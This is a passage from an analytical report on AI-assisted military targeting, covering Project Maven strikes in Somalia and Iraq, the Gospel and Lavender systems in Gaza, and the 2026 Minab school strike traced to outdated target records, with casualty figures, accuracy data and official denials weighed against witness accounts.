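| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths matches the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes did so in the first period, so the difference could be due to chance.

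The death counts are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' totals also vary. Its figures for the two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, but Common Dreams had earlier quoted an Airwars minimum of 92 for all the years since 2007. Airwars must have added cases or counted them differently.

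A bigger problem with blaming Maven is that other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Each of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Operators also unplugged the software early on, so it is an unlikely cause of whatever happened in those first months.

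The later record suggests that the number of strikes depends mainly on policy. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019, compared with 51 during Joe Biden's four years as president, when Maven spread throughout the US military. Maven could still have helped commanders who wanted more strikes by finding enough targets for them, which would fit its purpose, as The Intercept pointed out.

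The analysis therefore shows that harm rose when Maven arrived, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise or that Maven reduced harm. The Intercept wrote that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of these numbers, although looser rules could also have hidden a benefit. To separate the effects of Maven from those of the looser rules, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with other strikes under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

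### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. Airwars described her statement as the first such public statement about individual strikes.

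One of that night's strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The Pentagon later accepted killing one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent his family a condolence letter. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a CENTCOM spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

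Only the second answer expresses uncertainty, and it makes the first less convincing. An investigation can find no indication of AI either because nobody used it or because nobody recorded its use. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

People familiar with the platform told Manson that it could improve accountability, because it tags every piece of data and lets headquarters trace what happened. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has also created a standard notice for intelligence products generated with AI. These tags and notices can help an inquiry only if the military keeps them with the strike file and investigators ask for them.

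### Growth by 2026

The platform became important to daily operations during the war in Ukraine. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a term that avoided the word "targets." The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

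A senior Pentagon official told a conference that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps expanded its own access from 1 October. In March, the deputy defense secretary had ordered that the platform become a program of record, a status meant to secure long-term funding.

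Maven supported almost all of the American strikes on Iran, according to the commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters. "Supported" could mean that a model found the target, or only that an officer viewed an old target on the platform's map.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that language models had raised it further, to 5,000. These figures describe capacity. American forces actually hit about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, well above their daily average for the campaign.

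### How accurate the detections are

Published accuracy figures are older than the systems now in use. Manson reports that the first generation of models scored below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 percent. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, which means it made about two and a half times as many errors. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

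A 2021 Air Force test showed a different danger, overconfidence. An experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. An analyst who trusted that score would have expected nine in ten detections to be correct and accepted about three wrong ones for every correct one. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed unsuitable training data.

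These results are dated, because computer vision has improved and developers have retrained the Maven models many times since. But in 2026 officials gave figures for users, feeds and targets struck, not for accuracy. Air Force Times still used the 2024 figures when it wrote about the Iran war in March. Its only more recent figure came from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, and concerned different equipment. He said that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets his drones faced, because the rest were camouflaged.

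A newer overall score would still not show which kinds of errors the system makes. Missing a missile launcher and labeling a school bus as a launcher both count as errors, but the second is far more dangerous for civilians. A test of the software alone also does not measure how well an analyst works with it. Even perfect recognition would not correct an outdated record like the one suspected in the Minab strike.

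### Whether speed leaves more time for judgment

Supporters argue that machine analysis gives people more time to think and can spare civilians. Cukor wanted to reduce the mistakes that had led American forces to kill civilians, allies and their own troops. There is some evidence that detection models can help. Just before one drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had already been in view for 40 seconds. The Maven team later ran the same video through its software, which detected him in less than a second. The extra 39 seconds are valuable when a missile is about to launch, but this is one example, and it does not show how many false alarms the software would raise in a day.

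One Maven team member made a stronger claim, writing that the ten victims of the August 2021 Kabul strike would still be alive if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Kraus says the strike took place without any help from Maven. A detection model might have flagged the child whom the strike team missed, but it would have helped less with the earlier misreading of Ahmadi's stops and cargo. Another team member told Manson, about cases of friendly fire, that "the machine can't be worse than a human," but in the 2024 figures the machine was worse than humans at identifying objects.

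The shepherd example suggests a sensible division of labor, in which software looks for what tired people miss and people interpret it. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) accept that such systems may bring humanitarian benefits, but warn against assuming from the word "support" that the systems strengthen human decisions. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

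How long reviewers have for each target depends on how commanders use the time the platform saves. If it halves the work of preparing a target and the command asks for twice as many, reviewers have no more time for each one than before. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that AI helps leaders make better decisions faster, but the achievement he cited in September was the number of targets, 13,000 in 38 days. Manson told Hendrix that no one can judge the effect of this speed unless the military discloses how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

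## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In Israel's war in Gaza, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target, according to one of six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. No such figure has been reported for the American campaigns. Abraham (2024) published the officers' accounts in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine, six months after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 that began the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said.

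### What each program produces

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings as targets. The IDF (2024) says the system combines data from many sources and directs analysts to physical objects that may have a military link to an armed group. Israeli forces first used it in a 2021 operation.

Abraham's sources said Lavender uses mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100. The score expresses how likely the person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. The program learns which characteristics known members share and looks for them in everyone else.

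A 2021 book on such machines gives examples of these characteristics, including frequent changes of phone or address and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. If Lavender uses similar signs, they would become less reliable in a war, when civilians flee their homes and lose or swap phones.

A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks marked people and alerts an officer when one of them enters their family home. The officer can then mark the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined a tool that monitors evacuations, and questioned whether locating phones from cell towers is accurate enough for military decisions.

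### The demand for targets

About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then Israel's chief of staff, told the cabinet that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells this exchange from an Israeli newspaper. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. This total was more than twice that of the 51-day war of 2014.

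Ben Daniel argues that AI helped to close the gap, but the army had also changed its rules. *'A Mass Assassination Factory'* (Abraham, 2023) lists AI, looser limits on civilian deaths and wider permission to bomb non-military targets as apparent causes of the destruction.

In earlier wars, the officers told Abraham, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. There were a few dozen, and intelligence staff could check the evidence on each man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's armed wing. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so analysts did not know who most of them were. On this account, the new policy created work that people could not do by hand, so the army turned to software.

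### The 20-second check

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged 90 percent of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

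For junior suspects, the sources said, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He explained that it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required a prior assessment of expected civilian deaths.

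At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, so a hundred officers could finish them in just over two hours. If they spent an hour on each person, the same officers would need about 46 eight-hour days. A fuller review was therefore possible, though it would have slowed the campaign by weeks.

B.'s own pace is harder to explain by a shortage of time. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so he could have spent longer on each unless other duties filled his day. Another officer defended the short check as a deliberate choice. He said a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that war means accepting the machine's margin of error and the civilian deaths that result.

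At a 10 percent error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male can remove only women from that group. Most of the group were probably men, because B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. An officer who listened for a male voice would hear one and approve the wrong person. The reviewers of the Belgrade target made a similar mistake when they checked the coordinates against a database that contained the same error.

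The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 400 people, chance alone could put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The error rate also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the test in one place as identifying affiliation with Hamas and in another as identifying members of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct results, Lavender's error rate for militants was higher than 10 percent.

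The training data may have had the same flaw. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. A program trained on those workers' communications would be more likely to mark other civilians with similar habits.

Not everyone on the list was attacked, and the sources disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior suspects lasted. One said they happened only in the first week or two. But others said the army began relying on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks later. These accounts therefore cannot show how many people died because Lavender had wrongly marked them.

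B. also said he trusted the software's statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a person's judgment about whom to kill, which is a reason to use a score alongside human review. But the officers described a process in which the score had largely replaced that review.

### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the army treats a person as a suspected militant. Lowering the threshold catches more militants but also marks more civilians. The following invented figures show this trade-off in a town of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are militants.

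| Threshold | Militants marked | Militants missed | Civilians wrongly marked | Civilians as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 9% |
| 80 | 1,400 | 600 | 490 | 26% |
| 70 | 1,700 | 300 | 1,960 | 54% |

At a threshold of 70, the program wrongly marks only 2 percent of the town's civilians, but they make up more than half of the list because the town has 49 civilians for every militant. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 700 militants and 1,862 civilians. An error rate measured at one threshold therefore does not apply at a lower one. If the army checked its sample at a higher threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, the 10 percent figure is too low for that list.

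According to the officers, people chose Lavender's threshold. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a similar machine for finding "dangerous people". He said his side ranked the results and set the threshold, and stressed that people make the decisions. B. said officers were shouted at to produce more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, they attacked at a lower threshold. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program began to mark police officers and civil defense staff.

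Neither man said who had the authority to lower the threshold or whether anyone recorded the change. The tracking programs also seem to have been loosely controlled. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to them on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, he thought this was a serious decision, and he said such decisions were not made at high levels.

Changing a threshold can put thousands of people at risk at once, but an inquiry into a single strike could easily miss the change. Investigators would find that the victim's score was above the threshold and that an officer had completed the required check. They would have to ask separately why the threshold was set at that level that day.

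Sir David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, warned against "jumping to conclusions" about Israel's AI because outsiders had no independent access to it. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The officers' account of the threshold largely supports him, since the program could work as designed and still mark many more civilians after someone changed the threshold.

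### Preset limits on civilian deaths

The officers also described fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. One source said the limit for a strike on a junior suspect was 20 in the first weeks, and another said it was 15. B. said officers hardly considered civilian deaths in the first week. The limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and later rose again.

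The limits on civilian deaths were much higher for strikes on senior commanders. A source said the army authorized about 300 civilian deaths in an October 2023 strike on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said he needed special permission from the head of CENTCOM for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The usual American limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

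Officers needed an estimate of how many people were in the house to apply a limit. Abraham's sources said software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. That count was too low if all ten had stayed, and they might also have taken in relatives. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

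The signal that a target was home could also be hours old by the time of the strike. In one case, an officer understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

More civilians may have died because of the limits than because of Lavender's errors. One officer, A., gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army destroys 100 such houses, everyone inside dies, and ten of the people marked as militants are civilians. The strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent ten of the strikes and save 110 civilians, about 11 percent, but the other 900 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

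The army may not know the real proportions. In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. The sources said the army dropped this assessment for junior suspects to save time, and officers learned only whether the building had been destroyed. If so, nobody could use strike results to check whether Lavender was still 90 percent accurate.

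### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF said some of the claims were "baseless in fact" and others reflected a "flawed understanding" of its directives and international law, according to The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The IDF, which also published the reply itself, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

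A longer IDF explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026, describes the required review. A trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, taking legal and humanitarian considerations into account. The analyst may not rely solely on a Gospel suggestion or on a person's presence in Lavender, and must examine the underlying sources independently. The IDF says the programs make analysts better informed and reduce the risk of error.

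The IDF also denies applying preset limits to whole categories of people. Its procedures require a separate proportionality assessment for each strike, and it says it does not carry out strikes that fail this assessment. It uses several methods to estimate civilian harm. The IDF also says commanders must judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, not by its outcome.

On the other points, the IDF replied that Hamas places its fighters and military assets among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. It said that members of an organized armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy on this did not change during the war. It also said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided and that exceptional incidents are thoroughly investigated. It rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

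### Disputes over facts and over wording

Some of these statements conflict with the officers' accounts less than they seem to. A database can contain scores, so Lavender could be a database and still rank people. Something that is "not a list of confirmed operatives" could still be a list of suspected ones whom officers could attack after a brief check. According to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database, the IDF acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

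The statements on bombs and on legal policy can also be reconciled. CNN reported in December 2023 that, by American intelligence estimates, about 45 percent of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided, so most were guided. That is compatible with what three officers told Abraham, that the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects to save the expensive ones. The law may always have allowed Israel to target a junior fighter, even if the army's willingness to kill him at home with his family was new.

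The IDF and the officers also disagree about facts, including whether analysts examined the evidence on each person or checked only that he was male, and whether commanders weighed each strike separately or applied a fixed limit on civilian deaths to all junior suspects. Much of the IDF's reply sets out what its rules require, while the officers described what people did. The IDF could be describing its rules accurately even if officers ignored them, but the officers said their superiors had approved the shortcuts.

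The denial that Israel uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. In it, an Israeli commander described a machine that rates people by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped to find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. The denial covers any system of this kind, and at least one seems to have existed. The commander did not call it Lavender, so the denial could still be true of Lavender itself.

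The 20-second figure rests on one officer's description of his own work. Records of who opened which files, and for how long, could show whether the checks were that short, but the IDF has not published any. The British defense institute RUSI concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

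### New testimony and the investigations of 2026

In September 2026, Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The National (2026) reported that one witness says 20 civilian deaths became "a benchmark" for an acceptable attack. That matches one of the limits described in 2024, but it is not fully independent confirmation, because Abraham and Szor had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in earlier articles and the same person may be the source of both figures.

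The film also challenges the idea that careless review was the main problem. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. One officer told them he had cleared strikes in hundreds of cases where he knew families were going about their normal lives. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." If he is right about the objective, more careful identity checks would have spared some people but would not have changed the policy. A strike that kills the 15 civilians its planners expected also differs from the bombing of the Belgrade embassy, which nobody involved had meant to hit.

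The IDF rejected the film's allegations and said nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. It issued a more detailed rebuttal on 1 October. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported that the IDF denied that it had let AI select targets, approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignored the outcomes of strikes. The last denial contradicts the claim that the army stopped assessing strikes on junior suspects.

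Outside experts have drawn firmer conclusions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues more broadly that because the law applies to attacks one at a time, it gives little sense of the combined effect of thousands of them. Without access to the system, any legal judgment on Lavender depends heavily on the accuracy of the officers' accounts.

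The dispute over the overall death toll has narrowed. Ben Daniel notes that in January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000, after routinely disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's counts during the fighting. That total does not show how many people died in strikes that began with a Gospel suggestion or a Lavender score.

None of these accounts names an officer found at fault by an inquiry for a strike based on either program. The investigations that followed the film concern the people who took part in it. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *‘Blood libel’* that the IDF's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a legal review and an inquiry into possible leaks. Yehoshua (2026) wrote in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks* that the military was examining testimony from Unit 8200 and wanted help from Israel's internal security agency.

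In October Netanyahu called for criminal charges against participants in the documentary *NAZA*, according to Israel National News' *Netanyahu demands investigation into participants in NAZA film* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants* reported that his letter alleged offenses including security offenses and criminal defamation. The leak inquiry could establish whether the witnesses served where they said they did, but investigators would also have to examine the strikes to find out whether the witnesses' accounts are true.

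## The Minab school strike: how the error passed through the chain

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. One mistake about this building can be traced through more than ten years of records, whereas the officers who described Lavender were talking about a system and rarely tied their accounts to a particular house. Satellite images show how the school building had changed before the strike. It is harder to establish what happened inside the American military, because the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October and most of the account therefore comes from unnamed officials.

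### The strike and the death toll

The school in Minab, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Its pupils included children of Guard officers and children from local families. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the fullest account of the morning. The day was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

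Accounts differ on when the missiles hit and how many there were. Airwars (2026) records at least two missiles and cites a teacher who was in the yard with her preschoolers. She put the first at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Just Security puts the attack between 10:00 and 10:45 and counts three missiles. The later time fits better with the closing order and with the first social media posts, which appeared shortly after 11:30. Both sources relay accounts that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit them there. The principal could hardly have moved them in under a minute, so at least one witness has probably misremembered the interval.

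Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) gave an Iranian figure of at least 175. In July Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. But state media had first given 168 as the total killed. On 9 April the local prosecutor lowered that total to 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

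The early counts were unreliable partly because of the state of the bodies. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent could not be identified at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests. The old figure of 168 also became a symbol. Iran's football team wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168".

Airwars names at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. It adds a name supplied by a government official to its minimum count only after finding an independent source, so the count has risen over time. An earlier count was 152 dead, including 117 children. At least 95 other people were injured.

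As in Belgrade, the missiles hit the buildings they were aimed at, but the target file was wrong. They struck at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press. Satellite images described by TribLive show four base buildings destroyed and two more with impact points in the center of their roofs. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, concluded that every building, including the school, had taken a "picture perfect" hit, and thought planners had most likely misidentified the school. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base that day, and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war.

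### How a base building became a school

The school building used to be part of the base. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Its satellite images also show that the watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes an image from December 2025 that shows a crowd of people apparently playing in the yard.

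All of this information was public. Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of the school's website, and Albergotti notes that the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. The changes to the building are the best-documented part of the sequence, because anyone with access to satellite images can check them and several news organizations did so separately.

Two American agencies were well placed to notice the error. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies and examines satellite imagery of potential targets, and the DIA maintains the record of what each target is. When a DIA record is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it using the NGA's imagery. But the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and had not treated Iran's navy as a top priority. That may explain why a small naval base in Minab went so long without a proper review.

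The Minab error therefore began differently from the one in Belgrade, where an officer put the wrong location into a new file. The Minab entry was probably correct when first written and became false when the building changed, as in the hypothetical case of the warehouse that became a clinic. It is harder for investigators to establish when an entry became outdated and who neglected to update it than to find out who wrote a false one.

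### The analyst's note of 2019

Bloomberg reported in June that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the war while studying possible targets, according to a Russian state television summary, *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Shafirko, 2026). The analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database.

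The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, dates the note to 2019. It adds that staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that word did not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs. The people developing targets did not know it was a school. One of CNN's sources also said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

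These reports support each other less than the same number of independent reports would. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg accounts are so alike that they probably come from the same reporting, and an official who spoke to one newsroom may have spoken to others. Still, nobody has published a competing version, and the Associated Press had its own source.

The accounts leave some doubt about what the analyst wrote. The official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified a school, while the summaries of Bloomberg's report describe a note about changes at the site. A note identifying a school should have been enough to take the building off any target list, whereas one about a new fence and entrance would only have given someone a reason to look again.

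In either case, the analyst had done the difficult part by recording the change. The correct information was in the American intelligence system for about seven years, just as the embassy's correct address had been in a 1997 report that nobody copied into the databases. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target knew that someone was considering a strike and could telephone Naples, but in 2019 the analyst had no planned attack to object to. The analyst may reasonably have believed that recording the change was the same as reporting it.

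### The record that reached Central Command

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the "target coding" labeled the school building as a military target when the DIA passed its data to CENTCOM. Officers at CENTCOM then used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Two sources told Reuters that old intelligence appeared to have been used, and The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main finding with an American official and a person familiar with the targeting. The use of outdated data is the best supported of the claims that rest on anonymous sources, because three newsrooms reported it on the same day from several people.

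The label seems to have applied to the school building itself as well as to the base around it. ProPublica cites a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list and may have been mistaken for a military site. If planners inherited a list of buildings, they had less reason to examine each one than if they had only a general entry for the base and had to choose which buildings to hit.

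The main database for these records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA is supposed to replace it with the more automated Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but The Decoder reports that the change is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Outdated data had already been a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of the analysts assigned to these targets.

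CENTCOM's officers were responsible for checking what the DIA sent them. They could see a military label and probably a satellite image. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence was in place, and should have shown the separate entrances and perhaps the sports field. That may have been enough to make someone question the label, if they had compared the image with an older one or had looked at it without already believing the label. A newer image would also have helped, especially the one from December 2025 that showed people in the yard.

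In March, investigators did not yet know how the outdated record had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had newer information. Later reports about the analyst's note answer part of this. Someone in the intelligence system had the newer information, but it was not where target developers looked.

### Warnings that the records were old

There were signs that the label was old. CNN reported on 7 July, as quoted by Common Dreams, that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind potential targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the software staff use to develop targets. According to Yuan, both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use.

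Three people told CNN that commanders bypassed these warnings, and two of them cited "expediency". In the last stage before the war and for weeks afterward, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts could not update everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats that seemed most dangerous to American forces. When the attack began, many lower-priority entries, including the one for the Minab school, were still out of date, some by about ten years.

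That order of work made some sense, because a record of a mobile launcher can be wrong within hours and a missed launcher can kill American troops. A building's coordinates remain correct for decades, which can make an old record look safer than it is. But the building's use can change completely, and a record that misses this change is more dangerous to civilians than one with an outdated location.

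As described, the warnings concerned the Iranian records in general, and none singled out the school. An officer who sees the same alert on hundreds of entries learns very little about any one of them and may start to treat it as routine. That explains how people could click past the alerts, but it is a poor defense for approving the whole list, because if most records carry a warning, it is reasonable to conclude that most need checking.

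Senior commanders had the clearest opportunity to prevent the strike. They had the authority to delay a target, and according to CNN, they knew that many files were too old to rely on. They could have held back the entries that nobody had re-checked without knowing anything about Minab. CNN's account of what they knew rests on three anonymous sources, and the reports do not name the commanders or state how many warnings each saw. Cohen repeated the account later in July, but this is not independent confirmation because it came from the same newsroom.

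### A thousand targets in a day

The size of the opening attack created the pressure for targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. An Airwars analysis found that more sites were attacked in the opening days than at the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

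If the Pentagon AI chief's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours is right, about half were hit on the first day, and the pace then fell to roughly 330 a day. The Decoder cites a higher count from a Wall Street Journal report, which put the number at more than 3,000 in the first days and warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions lacked funding. By either count, the school was struck on an exceptionally busy day.

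The first day of the war was also the one planners had had the longest to prepare for. Albergotti's sources said the Guard complex in Minab would have been a deliberate target, taken from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The New York Times observed that officers sometimes leave information unverified when events move fast, as in the first days of a war, but Washington and its ally chose when this war would begin. The team in Kabul believed that a car bomb might reach the airport within hours, whereas nothing published about Minab suggests that the naval buildings would have become harder to hit, or more dangerous, if CENTCOM had waited.

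If an analyst took 30 minutes to re-check each target by comparing its record with a recent image and searching for the site online, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or five hours for a hundred analysts. The same hundred people would need about eight and a half working days to cover all 13,500 strikes of the campaign. The New York Times reported that the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands. The estimate is rough, because these analysts had other duties and half an hour is too little for a complicated site. Even so, a basic check of the fixed targets seems to have been feasible, taking days or weeks of staff time.

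### Vetting and the no-strike list

The Decoder reports that CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war. Formal vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone asked for it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

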